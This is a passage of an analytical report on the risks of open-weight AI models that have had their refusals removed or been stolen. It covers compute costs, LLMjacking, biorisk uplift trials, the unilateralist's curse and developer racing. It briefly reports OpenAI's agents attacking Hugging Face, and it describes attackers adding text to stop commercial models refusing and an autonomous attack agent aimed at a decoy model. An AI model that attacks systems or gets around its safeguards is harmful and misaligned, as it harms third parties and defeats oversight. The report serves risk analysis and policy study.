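A model with 8 billion weights needs only 4 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, but a model with a trillion weights at 8 bits needs 1,000 gigabytes. Just storing the larger model's weights takes eight data-centre chips with 141 gigabytes each.

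People mostly publish refusal-stripped models that they and their users can run, which helps explain why 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' census have 3 to 8 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, models of that size take up 1.5 to 4 gigabytes. They are much less capable than the largest open-weight models.

Renting chips makes the large models affordable for more people. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reports that cloud companies charged about $1.80 an hour for a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory in February 2024. At that price, the sixteen chips needed to hold the trillion-weight model would cost about $29 an hour, or $21,000 a month. That is expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for a successful criminal group.

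One machine can work on several tasks at once because they share one copy of the weights, but each task also needs memory for its own text. The eight 141-gigabyte chips have 128 gigabytes left after loading the weights. If each task needed 4 gigabytes, the machine could handle 32 tasks at once, and a thousand agents working in parallel would need 32 such machines, or 256 chips.

Prices from hosting companies suggest what running many agents might cost. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, had several models investigate the same scientific question. DeepSeek V4-Pro took about three and a half minutes and cost $0.05, and Kimi K3 at its highest effort took 27 minutes and cost $0.99. At those rates, one agent costs roughly $1 to $2 an hour. A thousand agents working around the clock would cost about $21,000 a day with DeepSeek and $53,000 with Kimi K3.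 These are rough estimates because they come from a single run of each model.

A state or a large firm can pay such bills for months, or already owns the machines. It also has engineers to get an unfamiliar model running and specialists to act on what the agents find. A hobbyist who obtained the same stolen file probably couldn't load it. The danger is that the hobbyist might post the file where better-equipped people could get it.

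### How a stolen model ages

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly it loses value, but some of the loss is predictable. If open-weight models continue to catch up with the leading closed models in about six months, the thief will soon have little that others can't download. The model's training data also contains nothing about software released later, although the model can look some of this up with web access. As defenders use newer models to find and fix flaws, an old model will find fewer that can still be exploited.

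For some uses, an unsafe copy stays dangerous as it ages. A model that can produce abusive images of a real person will be just as harmful in five years, and its information about a dangerous virus will go out of date much more slowly than its information about a web browser. A state with the stolen weights could also improve the model through further training, as Z.ai says it did with GLM-5.2.

Falling hardware prices also make a copy easier to run, so one that only a company can run today may later run on a much cheaper machine. As a copy ages, its holder's lead over everyone else shrinks, but the copy can still do as much as before.

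### Running models at someone else's expense

Google's threat analysts reported in September 2026 that cost was the biggest problem for attackers who wanted to use capable models. According to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*, the analysts also found that the average price of AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled during the year. Criminals usually avoid the cost through *LLMjacking*, using someone else's access to a model, or someone else's machines, without permission.

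Victims can face large bills. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google and its security company Mandiant found cases with more than $100,000 in charges in a single day and up to $1 million in total. One underground service sold unlimited use of what it claimed were the most advanced models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. An intruder who supplied that service with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million, or almost $2 per request.

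Other sellers offer discounts of up to 97%, and some promise a free replacement if the provider blocks an account, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google, said his team had seen only a few such incidents at the start of 2026 but "a real ecosystem" was now emerging (Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026)). Google sells security services. The largest bills it cites are worst cases, not typical ones.

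Attackers also look for models that companies have left open to the internet by mistake. Researchers at the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected model, and it received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* reports that one group sent the decoy its complete instructions for an attack. The group wanted the model to find targets, break in and steal databases and passwords, taking up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The decoy had no real model behind it, so the episode doesn't show whether the attack would have worked.

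Request counts can also overstate how much traffic targets AI systems. A similar decoy received over 113,000 requests in a month, but only 23% of the traffic was aimed at AI systems, according to Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them*. The rest was presumably the automated scanning that any new server attracts.

Someone who hijacks a commercial account gains access to a model but not an unsafe copy of it, and the model may still refuse requests. The group that contacted Symantec's decoy had added text to its request that was meant to keep a commercial model from refusing. A hijacked company server that runs an open-weight model is closer to an unsafe copy, because no outside provider sees the requests.

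Some intruders install a model of their choice on a victim's cloud machines. According to LB.ua, John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said a Chinese espionage group was involved in one such case. In another case, described by ITmedia, the intruder used the victim's cloud account to request extra graphics processors and kept them running at the victim's expense. Someone who does this can run a model stripped of its refusals that is much too large for their own hardware.

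Stolen computing power is unreliable, though. The $60 service announced several outages, probably because victims had noticed the break-ins and cancelled the keys. Victims tend to notice a bill of $100,000 a day, so hijacking suits a short burst of attacks better than months of steady work.

### How to measure what a copy adds

Sceptics often argue that unsafe copies add little danger, because criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and other AI models. Testing that claim requires assessing a model's *marginal risk*, which is the harm it adds beyond what its user could do without it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for doing this.

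The assessor first names a specific threat and who is likely to carry it out, then describes how much of this harm already happens and which defences already exist. Next, the assessor looks for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm and considers how easily defenders could deal with any added harm. Finally, the assessor states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before chatbots existed, and many email filters work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message. Showing that a model stripped of its refusals will write such an email therefore doesn't establish that it leads to more fraud. An assessor would have to find out whether more emails get through or more victims fall for them.

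Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the assessments incomplete. They stressed that these six studies weren't necessarily wrong, but couldn't prove an added risk by themselves. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives.

A simple formula helps to see where a copy could make a difference:

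harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

The marginal risk is the harm with the copy minus the harm without it. Suppose a group makes 100 attempts at fraud a day, each with a 1% chance of success, and so succeeds about once a day. If a model lets it make 1,000 equally good attempts, it succeeds about ten times a day, even though its members are no more skilled. A study that only tests whether a model makes people more skilled would miss this increase.

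How much an unsafe copy adds to what someone can do depends on what they could use instead. It may add a lot compared with a search engine but very little compared with a hijacked account on a better model. If providers made their accounts harder to hijack and their models harder to misuse, the same copy would add more.

### Abusive images

By 2024, copies of open-weight models had already made it easier to create sexual images of real people without their consent. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that people had long made such images with photo-editing software, and that one automated service had produced over 100,000 of them with older techniques. But they judged that open-weight models added considerable risk beyond what these tools already posed. Once someone has adapted a model to depict a particular person, people with no editing skill can use it.

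Hardware is hardly a limit either, since many image models run on a phone or laptop. Closed image services can block such requests, but users of open-weight models can easily get around any built-in restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues consider it infeasible to recall the general-purpose models, but platforms can act against models made specifically for this purpose and against the images themselves.

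Bengio and colleagues write that such harms are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains limited. This makes it hard to say how many of the images would exist without open-weight models. However, these models are the most common tools for making AI-generated child abuse images, so the uncertainty doesn't support the claim that they add little.

### Cyberattacks

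Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as low for one kind of cyber misuse, the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and there was no known case of criminals succeeding with an open-weight model. The rating depended on defenders keeping their better access to the best tools, and on better models not greatly changing the balance between attack and defence.

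Those assumptions look weaker now. In May 2026, Google's analysts identified a criminal group that had an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, and they believed AI had helped develop the attack. It was the first such case they had identified, according to *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (2026). In September they described an attacker who used a team of AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the agents fixed technical problems without human help.

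Neither case is evidence that the attackers needed an unsafe copy. But open-weight models can now do some of this work. Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network, and GLM-5.3 used published fixes to build working attacks on Firefox. The 2024 finding that nobody had succeeded with an open-weight model is therefore no longer a good reason to expect future attempts to fail.

An unsafe copy adds less to what someone can do if they already have other ways to use AI. A criminal can rent hijacked access to a stronger model for $60 a month, and the espionage group Vapor Panda apparently got what it needed from DeepSeek without removing the model's refusals. The main advantage of a private copy is that no provider can see the work or cut it off. That matters most in long operations, where an attacker whose account is blocked could lose weeks of progress.

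How much an unsafe copy helps also depends on the attacker. A state's hackers can already break into well-defended networks, so a model mostly lets them attack more targets at once. It may let a less skilled criminal run an attack they otherwise couldn't. Symantec's researchers thought the system that contacted their decoy lowered the skill needed for a broad campaign, because its operator only had to set a goal. Its individual techniques were not new, so organisations that keep their software updated and their servers closed to outside access would have been fairly safe from it.

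Unsafe copies probably still add little to routine fraud and simple break-ins, mainly because so many other tools are available. That claim is much less convincing for automated attacks on thousands of poorly maintained systems, where the number of attempts matters more than the quality of each one.

### Biology

Biological attacks could do far more damage, but they are extremely rare. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that people who want to carry out such an attack seldom have the expertise and resources. Some fear that a model could supply the expertise. The evidence on this is better than for most kinds of misuse, but it is mixed.

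Language models help beginners a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that beginners with language models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with an expert comparison. On a test of virology troubleshooting, experts averaged 22% and beginners with models 28%, while recent models working alone scored 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The beginners evidently got less out of the models than they could have.

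The results for laboratory work were different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of the time. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, so in that respect they resembled unsafe copies.

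Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

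The trial is good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, says that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, since beginners could get more help from newer biology models, more practice with the models and better tools built around them. They also suggest that participants may have needed more than their four hours of training to use the models well.

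The result may not hold for copies of newer models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the participants' conversations, found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the beginners' clumsiness was not the only thing that held them back. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. Someone with a copy of the older model would still get the bad advice today. Nobody has yet published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, so it is unclear how much the better advice would help a beginner who has to do the work by hand.

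Open-weight models may not be far behind closed models in the quality of their advice. In the blog post that compared models on one biology question, an expert gave Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 85% each for their best answers and Claude Opus 5 75%, while Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer. This is weak evidence, since one expert graded one question, and the question was a legitimate one about clinical samples. But the open-weight models answered it as published, so users would not have needed to remove refusals first.

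Specialists disagree about how much protection the physical work of building a bioweapon offers. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera argues that AI helps substantially with the first step, but that the later steps need equipment, materials and practical skill. If an attack takes seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. Making the first step certain would raise that only to about 1.6%.

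If AI helped with every step, raising each chance by the trial's factor of 1.4, from 50% to about 71%, the same arithmetic would give an overall chance of about 9%. That is probably too high, because the gains in the trial did not multiply in this way. Hong and colleagues estimated that models made people 1.3 times as likely to complete all three tasks in sequence, whereas simple multiplication would give almost 2.9. People who are good at one step tend to be good at the next, so the steps are not independent. For the same reason, Olvera's figure probably understates what a skilled person could do.

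*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) objects that the simplest route to causing harm requires only basic laboratory skills, and that security experts rely too much on attackers' inexperience to prevent harm. The trial gives this some support, since more than half of the beginners working without AI models managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult.

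Getting materials and equipment is a separate obstacle, which the trial did not test. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory and supplies, but an attacker would have to get these without attracting attention. Automation could eventually replace some of the manual skill. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory. An attacker without such a laboratory would have to use someone else's, and its owner could check customers' requests.

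For beginners using models from mid-2025, the evidence suggests that unsafe copies add little, or at most a modest amount, to what they can do. There is much less evidence about later models, and almost none about trained biologists, who could recognise the wrong answers that misled the beginners. Few trained biologists want to cause mass harm, but any who do would be better off with a copy that no provider monitors than with an account in their own name.

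## Why can a few rule-breakers undo the restraint of many?

A few rule-breakers could undo the restraint of many because anyone who publishes a dangerous model's weights makes them available to everybody, however careful other developers have been. This argument has several versions, in which the cause is chance, honest error, malice or competition. Each version relies on assumptions that hold for some kinds of harm but not others.

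### One defector in a hundred

Suppose *n* actors could each publish a dangerous model, and each has a probability *p* of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 100 actors each independently have a 1% chance of breaking the rules, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. To get that below 5%, each actor's chance would have to fall to about 0.05%. Having fewer actors also helps, since with ten actors at 1% each the chance is just under 10%. But the number of actors able to train a given model tends to grow as training gets cheaper.

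If 100 developers each have a 1% chance of publishing and decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is about 63%. Real developers don't decide independently, because they read the same research, face similar laws and watch one another. If they tend to make the same choice, 63% is too high. In the extreme case, where all 100 follow whatever one of them decides, the chance that anyone publishes is only 1%, but if one does, all 100 do.

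The formula also treats every actor as equally likely to defect. The overall result would be the same if one developer had a 63% chance of publishing and the other 99 would never publish. The AI industry is probably closer to this second case, because a few companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. If so, extra caution from the developers who are already careful achieves almost nothing, and the outcome depends on what those few companies decide.

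### Well-meaning developers who misjudge the danger

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that a harmful act becomes more likely as more people are able to do it, even if they all want what is best for everyone. This is the *unilateralist's curse*. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

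In the model, an act has a true value, which is negative if the act does more harm than good. Each actor estimates this value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and +1. An actor then goes ahead only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, which happens 16% of the time. If five actors decide separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84⁵, or 58%. With ten actors it is 82%.

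The group does badly because its most optimistic member decides for everyone. A typical estimate is about −1, which is correct, but the highest of five estimates averages about +0.16. The same problem occurs in auctions, where economists call it the winner's curse. The bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it and pay too much.

The unilateralist's curse describes the decision to publish weights fairly well. A developer has to weigh benefits to researchers and businesses against misuse that may happen years later, so honest estimates can differ widely. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. The curse is milder when people can reverse a mistake, but nobody can recall published weights.

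Commercial motives make the problem worse. Suppose each of the five developers would publish even at an estimated value as low as −0.5, because the release would attract customers. Each then publishes 31% of the time, and the chance that at least one does rises from 58% to 84%.

None of this shows that publishing weights is harmful. If the true value of publishing is positive, somebody will almost certainly publish under the same model, which is the right result. Developers' errors are probably not independent, because developers rely on many of the same tests. If they all underestimate a danger for the same reason, having fewer developers won't help much.

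Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their evidence before deciding, or that each require a higher estimate of the act's value when many others could also act. For four actors facing an act that is as likely to be good as bad, they calculate that the best threshold is about 1 instead of 0. If the true value is −1, the higher threshold reduces the chance that someone acts by mistake from 50% to 9%. Actors can also take a majority vote, which would wrongly favour the act only 3% of the time in the example with five actors.

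Scientists have managed this kind of restraint before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the following year. AI developers had no commonly adopted standard for publishing weights when Özcan and colleagues examined their practices in 2025. A national law can't fully replace such a standard, because the country most optimistic about the risk can still allow publication.

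The unilateralist's curse can also prevent restraint. If an agreement needs every country's signature, the country that thinks worst of it can block it for everyone, just as one permanent member can veto a UN Security Council resolution.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably opposed publication. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that deference to authority may have made people too cautious in the past. Neither reply settles whether today's AI developers publish too much or too little.

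### Someone who wants a catastrophe

Well-meaning developers can at least compare their evidence, but Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers people who would cause mass destruction on purpose. He imagines that physicists had discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not have kept the method secret forever or confiscated all the glass, and sooner or later some people would have used it.

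Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. He thinks the world is exposed because states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no global authority can reliably make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary enormously. A few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

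Even a tiny share of people willing to carry out an attack could be enough if many people are able to. Suppose one person in a million would use a weapon of mass destruction if they could. If only 1,000 people are able to, the chance that any of them would is 0.1%. If ten million are able to, about ten of them would, and at least one attack is practically certain. An unsafe copy of an AI model would be dangerous in this way if it gave many more people that ability.

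There is some evidence that people who want to cause mass harm exist. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. But the calculation assumes that people who gain the ability to cause mass harm are as likely to want it as anyone else. If the skills still take years of training, the people who acquire them may be unusually unlikely to want mass harm. The evidence so far doesn't show that models have removed the need for practical skill.

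Bostrom regards his hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Much of his paper concerns remedies such as intensive surveillance, which many people would consider dangerous in itself.

### Losing ground to less careful rivals

Competition can weaken restraint even when no one wants harm or misjudges the risk of it. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures couldn't keep up. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a new version of the policy without that commitment.

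Anthropic argued that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies a collective action problem as the main justification for narrowing the pledge. The overall risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so one company can't control it by pausing. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

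The argument makes sense, but it also suits a company that wants to keep selling new models, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered. It also doesn't mean every developer is bound to race. Suppose a developer scores the outcome 3 if it and its rival both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows down alone. Its best choice then depends on how it scores racing alone. If that outcome is worth 4, racing is better whatever the rival does, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth only 2, because an unsafe race endangers the winner too, slowing down is better as long as the developer trusts its rival to do the same.

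In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a way to build that trust. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower progress because AI is increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic committed to the first of his plan's three steps without waiting for anyone else, and will give outside evaluators employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its promises. The second step is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wants companies to slow down together because he still thinks that one company can't safely slow down much alone.

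OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow down. But Amodei insists that China must not overtake the United States as a result. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants limits on chip exports, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. Beijing dismissed the plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Measures that would make American companies feel safe enough to slow down may therefore make China less willing to join them.

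A lead over rivals gives a careful developer time to slow down. A developer six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra safety work and still release its model first. If a rival steals the weights, the developer loses that lead at once, and the rival also gets any dangerous abilities the developer was holding back. But the risk of theft is also a reason not to race, because a developer that trains models faster than it can secure them may be producing models for its rival to steal.

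People also disagree about how much a short lead matters. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", yet pushed to loosen restrictions on NVIDIA's chip sales abroad. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than demonstrates, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. A slightly better model doesn't automatically make a country militarily dominant, because dominance also depends on factories, energy and alliances. If a few months' lead matters less than those racing assume, whoever slows down alone also gives up less.

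### One use or many

A rule-breaker can undo other people's restraint most completely when a single use of a technology is enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom compares two technologies that each require five semi-skilled people to work for a year. If they produce one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they produce a pathogen that can kill billions after release at a single point, he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

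Most documented misuse of AI works differently, because the harm grows with the amount of use. Suppose there would be 1,000 serious AI-assisted frauds a day if all the world's AI computing power ran without safeguards. If the owners of 99% of it enforce rules that work, and the owners of the other 1% don't, there should be about ten a day. The rule-breakers still harm people, but the other owners' restraint prevents about 990 frauds a day. Bostrom makes a similar point about global warming, which would not be a problem if only a small fraction of the people able to drive or cut down trees did so.

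The figure of 1% is only a rough guide. Criminals attack the easiest targets first, so a small amount of computing power may do more than its share of the harm. If harm grew with the square root of computing power, 1% of the power would cause 10% of the harm. But 1% might achieve almost nothing in attacks that work only on a large scale, such as those that overwhelm a defence. A group that starts with little computing power may also gain more by hijacking other people's machines. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

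Publishing a model's weights has a larger effect than using them, because it gives the model to people who could never have trained it. But those people still need machines to run it. If most hosting companies refused to run a large model whose refusals had been removed, its users would be limited to hardware they owned, hijacked or rented from less careful hosts. That would still prevent much of the fraud the model could be used for, but it would do little to prevent a biological attack if one person could get enough help from a single machine.

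Restraint can be worthwhile even when a single group could cause a disaster, as long as each group is unlikely to cause one. If 100 groups run a dangerous model and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the overall chance is 63%. If 99 of them stop, it falls to 1%. The remaining group undoes the others' restraint only if it is very likely to cause a disaster itself, or if it gives the model to many more people.

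### Time to prepare

Restraint can also help by delaying a capability that others will eventually get. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues against trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, because any given level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reach. She imagines the uranium needed for a bomb shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, and would still miss some. She expects controls on AI to become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

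Toner still sees value in restraint. The delay between the first model with a dangerous capability and the point when that capability is widely available gives society what she calls an *adaptation buffer*. During that time, governments and companies know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could help power companies rework their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by withholding weights for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. If defenders learned of a capability three months before the first model had it, and an open-weight version followed six months after that model, they would have nine months to prepare.

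Slowing down the leading developers differs from withholding their models, and it can shorten the buffer before open-weight developers catch up. Suppose a leading company would develop a capability in January and an open-weight developer would match it in July. If the leader pauses for three months and the follower doesn't, the buffer shrinks from six months to three. If the follower can't progress without the leader's answers to train on, it matches the capability in October instead, and the buffer stays at six months. In both cases the leader has three more months to work on safety before it builds the model.

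Extra time only helps if someone uses it. Amodei writes that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense to him because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because current models offer much more to study.

Toner admits that her approach may fail if AI advances very quickly or if defences are hard to build. Her argument covers only misuse by people. She is less optimistic about adapting to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

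Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues also recommend adaptation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They note that controlling who gets a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such controls also block useful applications. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further. They expect restrictions to gain a few months at most and warn that a society that relies on them could be badly unprepared when they fail. Their warning is a good reason to use the delay to prepare, but even a few months has some value.

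### Who gets the better model first?

Defenders can use AI too, and those with access to the leading models should have better tools than someone with an older unsafe copy. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of programs that automatically search software for flaws. For years, these programs have searched on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. They became important tools for defence, partly because software makers had deeper access to their own systems than attackers did.

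Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that teenagers brought down major websites in the early days of the internet, before defences caught up. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk as AI spreads. To protect them, someone has to find their weaknesses, then pay for and install the repairs.

Restricting a model may hold back defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a state or a well-funded criminal group can steal weights, distil the model or buy access through a middleman, while a small hospital's IT staff usually can't. In Commey's basic example, well-equipped attackers need 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a withheld model, and defenders need 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders would have a substitute.

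These are assumptions, not measurements, and they don't mean the developer should publish. Casual criminals may have almost no way to get a substitute, so publication would help them more than it would help either of the other groups. Commey compares four policies, from offering a model only through a service to publishing it with few restrictions, and finds that each can be best under some assumptions.

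A developer can also give a model to selected defenders first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This works only if the defenders install protection before attackers find a substitute and before everyone else gets the model. Suppose a defender needs six months on average to install protection and has a six-month head start. Using Commey's figure for attackers, the chance of finishing in time is about 52%. Doubling the head start to a year raises it to 64%, but halving the average installation time raises it to 74%, so in this example helping defenders work faster does more than delaying wider release.

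*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), which models the release of Mythos Preview, also takes into account that attackers can prepare an attack before defenders can distribute a fix. Giving defenders a head start can offset this disadvantage, but leaks and slow installation of fixes make the head start less useful.

### Deterring defectors

Penalties could lower the chance that an actor breaks the rules. If they reduced it from 1% to 0.1% for each of 100 independent actors, the chance of at least one of them doing so would fall from 63% to just under 10%. Companies that want customers, investors and access to chips have a lot to lose, so penalties may work well on them.

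States are harder to punish, but other states can threaten them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whose paper Toner was answering, propose that rival powers deter each other from a dangerous bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. This threat is more credible against a huge data centre than against somebody running a downloaded model at home. It also would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, who would accept the consequences. Deterrence therefore works best on the few actors who can train and publish leading models, and much less well on the many who might misuse them afterwards.

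### "Others will do it anyway"

A developer that expects others to publish may decide that its own restraint makes little difference. If it thinks there is a 90% chance that someone else will release a similar model, it may feel responsible for only a tenth of the harm. If ten developers all reason this way, each one publishes because it expects another to, although none would have published if it had expected the others to wait.

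The reasoning also leaves out timing. Even if the model would have spread eventually, a developer that publishes it six months before anyone else would have gives defenders six months less to prepare.

The history of the atomic bomb shows how expecting others to act can lead people to abandon their own restraint. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and at first vowed to tell nobody. After the war began, he told colleagues because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and this started the British project, as Bostrom and colleagues recount. He later came to believe that he had overestimated the German threat. Many scientists on the American project also justified their work by the danger of a German bomb, but they continued after Germany's defeat.

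Sometimes other developers have already gone ahead with a release. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with models that people could already download. Such a comparison is much better evidence than a guess about what a rival might do. Even so, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

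80,000 Hours disputes the common claim that China would carry on if American companies slowed down. It expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, and Chinese developers also learn from American models' answers. When Malaysia began requiring permits for exporting AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. This suggests that enforcement can slow Chinese developers, though it doesn't show that they would stop, and buyers may have found other suppliers.

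### The facts that decide the argument

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers could investigate, at least in part.

| Question | Others' restraint achieves little if | It achieves more if |
|---|---|---|
| Can one use cause a catastrophe? | One person with a copy can start an epidemic | Serious harm takes many uses, scarce materials or a lot of computing power |
| How many actors could publish such a model? | Many, each deciding alone | A few, who compare evidence or fear the same penalties |
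| Do the followers depend on the leaders? | They would reach the capability on the same date anyway | They need the leaders' chips or answers |
| How quickly can defenders act? | Repairs take longer than the delay | Most targets can be protected in time |
| Whom does withholding a model delay? | Mostly defenders | Mostly attackers |
| Can rivals check each other's promises? | Each has to assume that the others are cheating | Inspectors can detect cheating early |

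Researchers know much more about how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models than about how long it takes to protect hospitals or power companies, or how many attackers have another route to a comparable model. A developer could learn some of this before a release by asking the intended defenders how long their last major security repairs took.

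## What can laws, platforms and governments still control?

Governments have the most control over an AI model before its developer publishes the weights. They can require the developer to guard the weights and test the model, or to get a licence before exporting it. After publication, they depend largely on the websites that host copies and the companies that rent out computers, and neither can control a copy on somebody's own computer. Defenders can prepare for such copies by fixing software flaws faster and making dangerous materials harder to buy.

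### Duties before release

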